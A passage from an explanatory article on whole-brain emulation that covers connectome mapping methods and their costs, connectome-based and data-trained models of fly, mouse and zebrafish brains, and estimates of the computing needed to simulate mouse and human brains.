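One of the advances is expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies and then make the tissue swell. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, which is too coarse for tracing the finest branches. If the tissue becomes 20 times as wide, details 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can separate them. Payne expects the method to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost.

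Another is to label each neuron so that software can tell it from its neighbours. E11 Bio, the non-profit organisation where Payne works, does this with a method called PRISM. The researchers inject a mouse's brain with viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 marker proteins. A random selection of the viruses infects each neuron, which then fills with the matching proteins. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are 262,143 combinations, excluding the one where all are absent. The combination acts as a barcode, and if fragments on either side of a damaged slice have matching barcodes, this suggests that they belong to the same neuron.

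In a pilot study on the mouse hippocampus, Payne and colleagues found that barcodes let software trace a neuron eight times as far before making a mistake. The result applies only to neurons that took up the markers. About 80 per cent of the cells had a barcode that was unique within the sample, and the team estimated that the whole brain contained about 100,000 different barcodes. Across 70 million neurons, an average of 700 cells would share each barcode. Sharing causes few problems when the cells are far apart, but long axons run past many neurons, so the team plans to increase the number of barcodes.

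The pilot covered 10 million cubic microns, or a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. A whole mouse brain is about 44,000 times as large. Payne planned to image ten times as much tissue each year and map a mouse brain within five years of December 2024, which leaves little room for delay. Payne and colleagues say that nobody has traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue measuring even one millimetre in each direction, and that mapping a mouse brain would require tracing them through about 500 such blocks.

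The third advance is PATHFINDER, Google's software for tracing neurons. It learned how neurons branch, curve and taper from thousands of examples that people had already checked. Before joining two fragments, it scores whether the result would look like a real neuron, and it rejects the join if not. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

Applying these claims to Payne's version of the Wellcome figures gives a rough idea of what they would achieve together. (The reduction for aligning and tracing is also Payne's, and comes from more efficient software.)

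| Step | Wellcome estimate, as adapted by Payne | Claimed reduction | Resulting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10 times | $30 million |
| Aligning and tracing | $800 million | 10 to 100 times | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 80 times | $90–260 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | $130–370 million |

The total is somewhat above $100 million. It is closer to another estimate in Schons's essay, that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions if proofreading is mostly automatic by then. Later ones would cost tens of millions each because the microscopes would already be paid for. To bring the first down to $100 million, barcodes would have to save more proofreading than PATHFINDER does alone.

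The calculation is probably optimistic. The reductions are mostly claims by the methods' developers, and they come from different kinds of image. PATHFINDER's developers tested it on electron microscope images of mouse cortex, so it might save less work on expanded tissue. The result also depends heavily on the original cost estimate. If proofreading with older methods would cost $70 billion, an 80-fold reduction would still leave a cost of almost $900 million.

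Proofreading was still a serious obstacle in 2026. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) call it the step that limits the speed of the whole process. They released more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders, from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps, so that others can train software to proofread. Januszewski and Jain, whose team builds PATHFINDER, write that checking and labelling a fly brain still takes people years.

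Public funders are working to a longer timeline than Schons's five years. The US National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The claim of a very large fall in cost looks well supported, since PATHFINDER already removes much of the most expensive work. Reaching $100 million in five years is much less certain, because it requires several methods to work together on a volume thousands of times larger than the barcoding pilot's.

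According to Schons's account of the Wellcome report, imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume, so the same microscopes would need about 15,000 years. Schons roughly extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, even assuming automatic proofreading.

### What a map leaves out

Even a perfect wiring diagram of a mouse's brain would not show the strength of each synapse, which Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory assumes is known. Electron microscopes show how big a synapse is, so many modellers would like to infer its strength from its size.

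Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, compared the strength of connections between neurons with the size of their synapses in slices of mouse cortex. They recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and measured how much a spike in one cell raised the voltage in the other. They then used light and electron microscopes to examine every place where the two cells seemed to touch, and measured the area of the postsynaptic density, a patch of proteins on the receiving side of a synapse.

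The strength of the connection increased linearly with the area. For these cells, at least, a modeller can therefore estimate strengths from the synapse sizes in a map instead of giving every synapse the same value. Size is also fairly easy to define because the different parts of a synapse tend to grow together, so *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* treats their sizes as interchangeable.

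The result is encouraging, but it covers only excitatory connections between one broad class of cell in one part of the mouse cortex. Inhibitory synapses and synapses in other regions or species might follow a different rule. The strength of a synapse also changes over time. The team concluded that each synapse has several sites that can release packets of neurotransmitter at once, whereas neuroscientists had generally thought that a synapse releases one packet at a time. The University of Zurich says that this lets synapses adjust their strength more dynamically than researchers had thought. A map made from dead tissue records the size of a synapse at one moment and misses these adjustments.

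Researchers also can't tell from synapse size which ion channels a cell has or which neuropeptides it can detect. Expanded tissue can help because they can stain it for particular proteins. In the PRISM pilot, researchers stained five synaptic proteins as well as the barcodes, and used two of those proteins to find about 9 million likely excitatory synapses. Nobody knows how many proteins a good model would need, but Schons warns that it could be hundreds. The pilot stained 23 targets in seven rounds, and 18 of those targets were for the barcodes.

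Since researchers probably won't be able to record all the neurons in a mammal, Zanichelli and colleagues propose working out the link between structure and activity in small animals first. They would record most of the neurons in an animal, stimulate some of them to see what they affect, and then map the same animal's wiring and proteins. A model trained on many such animals might learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure. Researchers could then apply the model to a mouse or human brain that they had mapped but only partly recorded.

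The plan depends on the rules being similar across species. The worm gives some reason to doubt this, because most of its neurons don't spike and its chemical signals reach far. Recordings from a small part of a mouse's brain could show whether a rule learned in fish also works there. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

Work on zebrafish is the furthest along. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larva as it performed tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, although Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper. By September 2026 the team had released a preliminary version of the combined data, but not the fully proofread map.

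## Brain models tested against living animals

Some modellers start from a connectome and calculate what activity its wiring should produce. Others train an artificial neural network on recordings until it can predict new ones, often without using the wiring. If the trained networks became good enough, researchers might be able to simulate a brain without understanding its circuits in detail. Researchers judge both kinds of model by comparing their predictions with what a living animal does.

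### A fly brain built from its wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a model of 127,400 point neurons. An earlier model, described in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, had 20,089 neurons and simulated the brain at rest. The newer model lets experimenters activate chosen neurons and see which others respond.

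To set the strength of each connection, the team multiplied its number of synapses by 0.275 millivolts, the same value throughout the brain. They made the result positive if the sending neuron excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them. They classified each neuron using software predictions of the neurotransmitter at each synapse. If more than half of a neuron's output synapses were predicted to use GABA or glutamate, they treated the whole neuron as inhibitory. They treated all other neurons as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin.

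A model neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. The effect of an incoming spike builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and at its peak raises the voltage by only about 16 per cent of the connection's strength. By the model's equations, a single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. With weaker connections, it takes several spikes close together.

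The constant was the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps to extend the proboscis, the tube through which the fly feeds. Since they tuned the model to produce this response, it doesn't count as a successful prediction. But the response depends on the wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, activating the sugar neurons drove MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the strengths were unshuffled.

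The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding area. The team activated each type in the model at 50 spikes per second and noted whether MN9 fired. They then activated the same types in living flies, which were engineered so that light would turn on the chosen cells, and watched whether the proboscis moved.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
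| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Most types don't move the proboscis, so predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87 per cent of them. Stronger evidence for the model is that 10 of its 11 predictions of movement were correct.

Some of the model's predictions were new. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e, which respond to low concentrations of salt, might attract flies to salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to block the response to strong sugar. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution but still responded to a strong one, as predicted. The model also predicted which neurons flies need in order to drink water. The team silenced six of these neuron types in living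 flies, and drinking responses fell in five cases.

As an independent check, the team applied the model to grooming. Flies clean their antennae when sensory neurons there detect movement. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to a cell called aBN1, which triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group activated aBN1 strongly, though one might expect both to do so from the synapse counts alone. Imaging in living flies confirmed the model's result. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference. Nobody had tested that explanation in a fly when the paper came out.

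Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent held. Without the 106 cell types in the large test, the share was 84 per cent. Some of the checks used results that were already known, so they are weaker evidence than the new experiments. Raising or lowering the fitted constant by 30 per cent still left between 85 and 88 per cent of the predictions correct. The treatment of glutamate mattered more. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and when the team assumed that it always excites them, bitter tastes no longer inhibited feeding in the model.

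Most of the errors were predictable. All the model neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent one does nothing. In a living fly, a cell can start a behaviour by silencing another cell that was suppressing that behaviour. Shiu and colleagues suspect that a cell type called Phantom works this way, because activating it extends the proboscis in flies but not in the model. Another cell type, Usnea, has no important role in the model, but flies need it for feeding. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, this had the same effect as silencing the cells. This suggests that Usnea relies on chemical signals that the model leaves out.

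A model built from wiring did well in the fly, while Randi and colleagues' wiring model of the worm did worse than guessing the average. This is partly because the fly tests were easier. They mostly checked whether a neuron would respond at all, and Shiu and colleagues warn that their model's exact firing rates are probably wrong. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in every pair of neurons. The fly's brain may also divide more neatly into separate circuits. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models activity from the fly's wiring, and in that model activity mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons. If the same is true in living flies, a model could predict feeding correctly while getting much of the rest of the brain wrong. Researchers would have to stimulate neurons in living flies to find out how far signals really spread.

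### Training a connectome to see motion

Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse the same strength. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, inferred the unknown strengths from the task the circuit performs. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

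The connectome showed which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between one type and another. The team assumed that all cells of a type are alike, which left 734 numbers to estimate. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate well over a million.

They then trained the model on video clips, adjusting the 734 numbers until a second, smaller network could estimate from the model's activity how the image was moving. The second network received only one moment of activity at a time, so the simulated circuit had to detect the motion. The team used no recordings from flies to build or train the model, so they could test it against published recordings.

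The predictions agreed with results from 26 studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to dimming, and the trained models, taken together, were right about all 32. They also correctly singled out T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors. Accurate predictions required both the wiring and the training. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted responses to brightness well but responses to direction poorly. Trained models with only a rough wiring diagram, showing which cell types connect but not which individual cells, did poorly in general.

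Parameter degeneracy appeared here, as it did in the lobster's stomach circuit. The team trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task and got different solutions. One subtype of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. In some models the cell did the same, in others it responded to downward motion, and in others it had no preferred direction. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the models with the correct direction and 5.316 for those with the direction reversed, a difference of less than half a per cent. Performance on the task is therefore only weak evidence of which solution the fly uses.

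In the models with the reversed direction, two cell types that feed into T4 had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. A single recording from T4 in a fly would therefore rule out those models and their incorrect predictions about the other two cell types. Wiring and training can narrow the possibilities enough for researchers to choose between them with a few recordings, much as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory predicts.

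Lappalainen and colleagues also studied when their method should work. They used artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits as stand-ins for brains, and tried to predict each network's activity from its wiring and task. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when each neuron connected to 10 per cent of its possible partners, but 0.38 at 80 per cent. Adding even rough measurements of connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases. This is encouraging for connectomics, because real brains are sparsely connected and synapse size gives some information about connection strength.

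The method requires knowing what a circuit is for. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, and engineers already had suitable training videos. Defining a training task for a brain region that contributes to planning or memory would be much harder.

### A digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built digital twins of the mouse visual cortex without a complete connectome, which no one has for the mouse. The twins predict how individual neurons in a particular mouse will respond to what it sees. The researchers held each mouse's head still above a treadmill, showed it videos and recorded its neurons' activity with calcium imaging. The model's inputs are the video and the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size.

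Most of the model is a shared core, which the team trained on more than 15 hours of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. To make a twin of another mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the parts that link it to that animal's eyes, behaviour and neurons.

A neuron's response varies each time a mouse sees the same video, so no model can predict it perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by an estimate of the best correlation any model could achieve, which makes 1 the best possible score. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the twins scored above 0.65 for the typical neuron. Models trained only on that mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. A score of 0.65 still leaves more than half of a neuron's predictable variation unexplained, because the share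 explained is the square of the score, or about 0.42.

The twins also worked for kinds of image they had not been trained on, such as moving dots, striped patches, visual noise and still photographs. Experimenters often use striped or drifting patterns to find the angle that a visual neuron responds to most. For the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preferences, the angle in the twin was typically within 4 degrees of that in the mouse.

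Although the training data included no anatomy, the model captured some information about it. The team predicted each neuron's anatomical type, out of 11, from the set of numbers that links the neuron to the shared core. The predictions were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance. Other researchers found that the same numbers help to predict which neurons connect, beyond what can be predicted from the distance between them.

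The results are strong, but the twins represent only excitatory neurons in part of the visual system of a mouse that is watching a screen and has no decisions to make. Wang and colleagues say the next step is to cover more brain regions and natural behaviour in freely moving mice.

### Forecasting a zebrafish's brain

A digital twin of the visual cortex predicts the response to an image. Predicting the activity of a whole brain is harder, because much of it originates inside the brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of how well models predict whole-brain activity. Its data come from a larval zebrafish whose wiring Harvard, Janelia and Google are also mapping. The researchers recorded 71,721 of its neurons about once every 0.9 seconds for two hours, while showing it nine kinds of moving or flashing display. They held its head still but left its tail free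 so that it could try to swim.

A model receives either the last 4 measurements or the last 256, which cover almost four minutes, and predicts the next 32, or about half a minute. The score is the average gap between predicted and recorded activity across all neurons, so lower is better. Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two simple rules. One repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other uses the neuron's average response at the same point in other repeats of the display.

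Most of the models beat both rules, but not in every test. When models had to predict half a minute ahead from only four measurements, fewer than half of the test runs (53 of 120) beat the rule based on repeats of the display. Errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably plays a part in learning and memory, than elsewhere in the brain.

The best model for short histories works directly on the microscope's three-dimensional video. As of February 2026, according to *Aster* (2026), its average error one step ahead was 0.0182, the lowest for any model designed by people. Aster, an automated system that writes and improves programs, produced a model that matches this error and needs much less computing. The error is small on the benchmark's scale, where activity runs from about −0.25 to 1.5, but even a crude forecast will have a small average error if most neurons are quiet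 most of the time. Nobody knows how low the error could go, because some of the brain's activity is random and some depends on things the researchers didn't measure, such as smells. The tie could mean that both models are near the limit, or only that there is a better method that neither uses.

More worryingly, information about other neurons did little to improve the forecasts. Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* that only the video model consistently benefited from it. Other models did about as well when they forecast each neuron from its own past alone. Neurons do influence one another, so these models must be missing much of how the brain works. They can still score well because calcium signals change slowly, so a neuron's recent activity is a good predictor of its activity over the next second.

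Immer and colleagues also tried training their model first on recordings from other fish, but this did not help, even with about ten times as much extra data. In mice, by contrast, pooling data from different animals helped a lot. One possible reason is that different mice process images in similar ways, which a shared core can learn, whereas short forecasts in the fish depend mostly on each neuron's most recent activity.

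Models with more biological detail have not yet made better forecasts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes one that adjusts each simulated neuron's physical properties according to its recent activity. It performed about as well as the models that forecast from activity traces, but worse than the video model. Adding the brain's wiring may improve the forecasts, and researchers can test directly how much it does once they finish mapping this fish's brain.

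### Stanford's plan for people

Stanford University wants to make a digital twin of the human brain. In The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Natalia Mesa reports that the university's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project on 2 November 2026. The team plans to scan about 100 people for a total of 14,000 hours over five years and train an AI model on the results. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are paying for the project, with further money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

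The Transmitter notes that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful. The most obvious difficulty is the kind of data it will collect. The project will use powerful functional MRI scanners, which measure blood oxygen and flow, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Magnetoencephalography is fast, but neither method can follow individual neurons throughout the brain. The project plans to record roughly 900 times as many hours as Wang and colleagues used for their shared core, but each hour will contain much less detail about individual neurons.

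A model trained on such data might predict which regions of a person's brain will respond to a film or a sentence. It could not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for an emulation, because it would contain neither individual neurons nor their connections. Fudan University's Digital Twin Brain, by contrast, simulates individual neurons.

### Whether prediction can replace understanding

For some purposes, researchers can rely on a model that accurately predicts how a mouse's neurons will respond, without needing a theory of its visual cortex. Such a model, called a digital twin, lets them run experiments that would be impossible in the animal itself, even after they have cut up its brain for mapping. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a study that screened more than a million images for each neuron. A living mouse would have to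 watch for almost six days without a break to see that many at two images per second.

But they acknowledge that their conclusions depend heavily on the twin rather than on direct experiments. Twins can be wrong in ways that matter for such work. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* compared a twin with measurements from the mouse. The two matched well on which angles neurons prefer, but the twin tended to place the area of the screen that each neuron responds to too close to the centre. This might be a flaw in the twin or in the older method of measurement. Experimenters can reduce the risk by using a twin to find a promising image and then showing that image to a mouse. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* included a check of this kind.

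The mouse twin has a more basic limit. It can't predict what would happen if a drug or an injury silenced some of the cells, which is one of the main things doctors would want from a brain simulation. Its neurons aren't connected to one another. Each takes its activity from the shared core, so deleting one doesn't change the others. Zebrafish models that forecast each neuron separately have the same limit. The fly models can make such predictions because they represent the connections through which one cell affects another.

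Learning is a problem for both kinds of model, because the connections in those of Shiu, Lappalainen and Wang are fixed once the models are running. If a mouse learned that a striped pattern meant food, its neurons might begin to respond differently to stripes, and researchers would have to record them again to update the twin. Results in new situations are mixed. The mouse twins performed well on new images. In zebrafish, Lueckmann and colleagues left one type of display out of the training data, and the video model's advantage on that display lasted only one step.

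A model can also predict well without explaining much. Wang's twin can predict that a neuron will respond to a certain pattern, but its internal steps don't correspond to cells and synapses, so they don't show how the mouse's circuit produces the response. Lappalainen's model has steps that correspond to cells and synapses, so it can show how the fly's circuit might work. Its T4 cells detect direction because excitation arrives quickly and inhibition arrives later and from one side, which agrees with experiments. Such an explanation can still be wrong, as in the models with the reversed direction, but experimenters can test it.

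The fly models also required a good deal of prior knowledge. Shiu and colleagues had to know which neurotransmitters are inhibitory. Lappalainen and colleagues had to know what the circuit does and how to sort its neurons into types, and their predictions became much worse when they merged the types into a few broad groups. Both teams chose circuits that biologists had already studied closely, because they needed existing findings to check their results against. So it is unclear how well the same methods would work in parts of the brain that nobody understands.

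The claim that modellers can do without detailed understanding seems right for predicting how recorded neurons respond under familiar conditions, but so far it seems wrong for predicting the effects of changes to the brain. Training models on many experiments in which researchers stimulate or silence neurons might improve the second kind of prediction, and Zanichelli and colleagues call for such data.

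### The lack of an agreed test

The published scores are hard to compare because they use different measures. Shiu and colleagues count correct predictions, Wang and colleagues use a corrected correlation, and ZAPBench uses an average error. Even average errors can measure different things. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) measures errors in the estimated probability of a spike, whereas ZAPBench measures errors in the brightness of a calcium signal. The paper's average error for predicting the next moment of activity is below 0.02, which is numerically similar to the best ZAPBench score.

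An average error can also favour unrealistic models. Suppose a neuron is silent 90 per cent of the time and has an activity of 1 for the other 10 per cent, at unpredictable moments. A model that always predicts silence has an average error of 0.1. A model that is active at random 10 per cent of the time imitates the neuron much better, but its error is 0.18 because it misses most of the real bursts and adds false ones. Lueckmann and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest adding measures of whether the predicted activity has realistic patterns over time.

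Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard criteria as one of the main challenges for the field. They want models tested on behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as on predicting activity.

In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed a test of behaviour called the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine has to converse like a person. In the embodied version, an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as its living counterpart. An artificial mouse, for example, would have to move, explore and cope with surprises as a real mouse does. This would be a demanding test of the flexibility that digital twins lack. However, Zador and colleagues meant it mainly as a goal for AI, and a machine could pass with an internal design quite unlike a brain's. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, passing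 would show that the machine simulates the animal but not that it emulates it.

Researchers testing for emulation have to look inside the model, but they rarely know the true mechanism in a living brain. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a test that uses a simulated zebrafish whose workings are fully known. Researchers train models on the simulated fish's activity and score them on how well they predict it, including its responses to a type of display that was not in the training data. They also compare each model's internal connections with the true ones, and check whether the model responds to a brief disturbance as the simulated fish does. If a model predicts responses to the unfamiliar display well, they expect that it has probably found the right mechanism. If they are right, experimenters could use predictions in new conditions as evidence about mechanisms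 in real fish.

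## How much computing a brain model needs

Computing power does not limit models of worms and flies. Schons says a modern laptop can comfortably run an insect-sized brain. Mammal brains are harder to simulate because they have far more neurons and synapses, and every detail added to the model multiplies the computation. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step. A petaFLOP/s is a million billion (10¹⁵) of these per second, and an exaFLOP/s is a thousand times more.

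### The cost of one neuron

The simplest widely used spiking model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, is a point neuron with one equation:

τ d*V*/d*t* = *R I* − *V*

*V* is the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value, and d*V*/d*t* is how fast it changes. *I* is the incoming current and *R* is the membrane's resistance, so *R I* is the voltage the cell would settle at if the current stayed constant. The time constant τ sets how quickly *V* approaches that value. When *V* reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets *V*.

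A computer has to solve the equation in small time steps. For a step of length Δ*t*, the new voltage is *V* + (Δ*t*/τ)(*R I* − *V*). This takes four operations and a check against the threshold, since the program calculates Δ*t*/τ only once. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, *R I* is 25 millivolts and the threshold is 20 millivolts. With steps of one millisecond, the voltage rises by 1.25 millivolts in the first step and 1.19 in the second, and the neuron fires after 32 steps. This requires 4 operations per simulated millisecond. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds time the spikes more precisely but require 40 operations per simulated millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same range, 4 to 40, for this model in practice.

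This model has a threshold but no ion channels to explain it. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which came out of experiments on the giant axon of the squid, includes the channels:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*₁ *m*³ *h* (*V* − *E*₁) − *g*₂ *n*⁴ (*V* − *E*₂) − *g*₃ (*V* − *E*₃)

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Here *V* is the actual voltage across the membrane. The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak, in that order. Each *g* is the membrane's conductance when all the channels of that kind are open, and each *E* is the voltage at which the current through them would stop. The channels contain three kinds of gate, and *m*, *h* and *n* are the fractions of each kind that are open. A sodium channel conducts only when three *m* gates and one *h* gate are open, and a potassium channel needs four open *n* gates. If *m* is 0.5 and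 *h* is 0.6, then 0.5³ × 0.6, or 7.5 per cent, of the sodium channels conduct.

Each gate has an equation of its own. For *m* it is

d*m*/d*t* = *a*(*V*)(1 − *m*) − *b*(*V*) *m*

where *a* is the rate at which closed gates open and *b* is the rate at which open gates close. Both depend on the voltage. The equations for *h* and *n* have the same form but different rates. This is how a spike starts, because a rise in voltage opens *m* gates, which lets in sodium and raises the voltage further. It ends when the slower *h* gates close and the *n* gates open.

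The computer must now advance four equations instead of one. The rates contain exponentials, which each take many operations to compute, and the time steps have to be short because a spike lasts only about a millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the model takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond.

The Izhikevich model is a popular compromise with two equations and four adjustable numbers. It can produce bursts and other firing patterns that the leaky model can't, and it takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond if run coarsely. But its behaviour can change with the length of the time step, and running it more accurately can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond, which removes much of its advantage.

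Adding compartments multiplies the computation again. Each compartment has its own equations, plus a term *k*(*U* − *V*) for the current from each neighbour, where *U* is the neighbour's voltage and *k* is how easily current flows between the two. Five compartments therefore need roughly five times as much computation as one. The table applies these figures to whole brains, counting neurons but not synapses, and assumes 300 to 1,200 operations per millisecond for one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment.

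| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Mouse, 70 million neurons (petaFLOP/s) | Human, 86 billion neurons (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4,000–40,000 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.3–3 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 0.3–1.2 million | 0.02–0.08 | 26–100 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 1.5–6 million | 0.1–0.4 | 130–520 |

Schons's estimate of 1 to 10 million operations per second for a fairly simple neuron and its synapses is close to the figure in the table's bottom row. Real projects can need far more. According to *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a new brain simulator, a model of the mouse cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s. That is about 800 million operations per neuron per second of computing, more than a hundred times the highest figure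 in the table.

### The cost of the synapses

In the simplest synapse model, a spike makes the receiving cell's current jump by a fixed amount. A real synapse's response rises and fades over several milliseconds, so better models track it with one or two numbers per synapse. Some also make the effect depend on the receiving cell's voltage.

Synapses also change with use. The Tsodyks-Markram model gives each one a store of neurotransmitter that is depleted by spikes and refills over time. If a spike uses half of the store, a second spike straight afterwards has half the effect. Lasting changes need further rules, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. The program then has to track recent spikes in both neurons and update the synapse's strength when either fires.

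These calculations are small, but a mouse brain has a great many synapses. At 500 million per cubic millimetre, the density in the mapped piece of cortex, a brain of 440 cubic millimetres would have 220 billion synapses, or about 3,100 per neuron. This estimate is rough because other regions have different densities. If the program updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, with two to four operations per update, simulating the synapses takes 4 to 9 petaFLOP/s, at least ten times as much as simulating five-compartment neurons.

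On their website, Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar figure of 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for a whole mouse brain.

A program can avoid most of this work through event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. In models of energy use in the rodent cortex, the assumed firing rate is about four spikes a second per neuron. At that rate, each synapse needs four updates a second instead of 10,000, and five-compartment neurons would take more computing than the synapses. Waiting for a spike doesn't reduce accuracy if the synapse's response fades according to a known formula, because the program can calculate in one step how far it has faded since the last spike. The method suits Hodgkin-Huxley neurons less well, because their voltage and gates are always changing. It also saves less when a large, densely connected network is very active, because the program then spends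 much of its time keeping track of events.

Memory use also depends mainly on the number of synapses. Storing two four-byte numbers for each synapse takes about 25 kilobytes per mouse neuron, or 1.8 terabytes for the whole brain. The website's estimate is 1 to 2 terabytes.

### From a mouse to a human

The human cortex alone has about 164 trillion synapses. Simulating them at two to four operations per synapse every 0.1 milliseconds would take 3 to 7 exaFLOP/s, and storing them at eight bytes each would take 1.3 petabytes of memory. The website's estimates for a human brain are similar, at about 10 exaFLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates about 2 petabytes, allowing 100 bits to record the location, type and strength of each of 170 trillion synapses.

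Computers this powerful exist. The company xAI built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), to train AI models. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that it could in theory exceed 100 exaFLOP/s at low numerical precision, which is ten times the website's estimate for a human brain.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that having a mind may take only a fraction of a human brain, since the cerebellum contributes little to thought and people born with a single hemisphere can live normally. But leaving out the cerebellum would save little computing. It has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but the largest model of it has only 5.4 trillion synapses, about 3 per cent as many as the cortex.

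### Why estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a much wider range for a human brain, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. At 10¹⁵, the model tracks the average activity of groups of neurons, without individual spikes (level 3 on their scale). At 10³⁰, it tracks how complexes of proteins are distributed inside each cell (level 9). Their figure for a network of spiking neurons (level 4) was 10¹⁸, within a factor of ten of the website's estimate.

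Most of the experts polled expected the answer to lie between levels 4 and 6, but even within those levels the estimates range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second. One of today's largest computers might be enough for the low end, while the high end would take millions of them.

Simulating every atom in a human brain is infeasible. Molecular dynamics programs, which calculate the forces between atoms, advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). A human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, so simulating one second would take 10¹⁵ steps of 10²⁶ updates each, or 10⁴¹ updates in total. Even at one operation per update, the El Capitan supercomputer, which can do 1.74 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, would need about 100,000 times the age of the universe. Zanichelli and colleagues note that molecular simulations usually cover nanoseconds and at best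 a few microseconds, whereas ion channels often take milliseconds to open or close. They expect these simulations to help indirectly, by supplying realistic values for simpler models.

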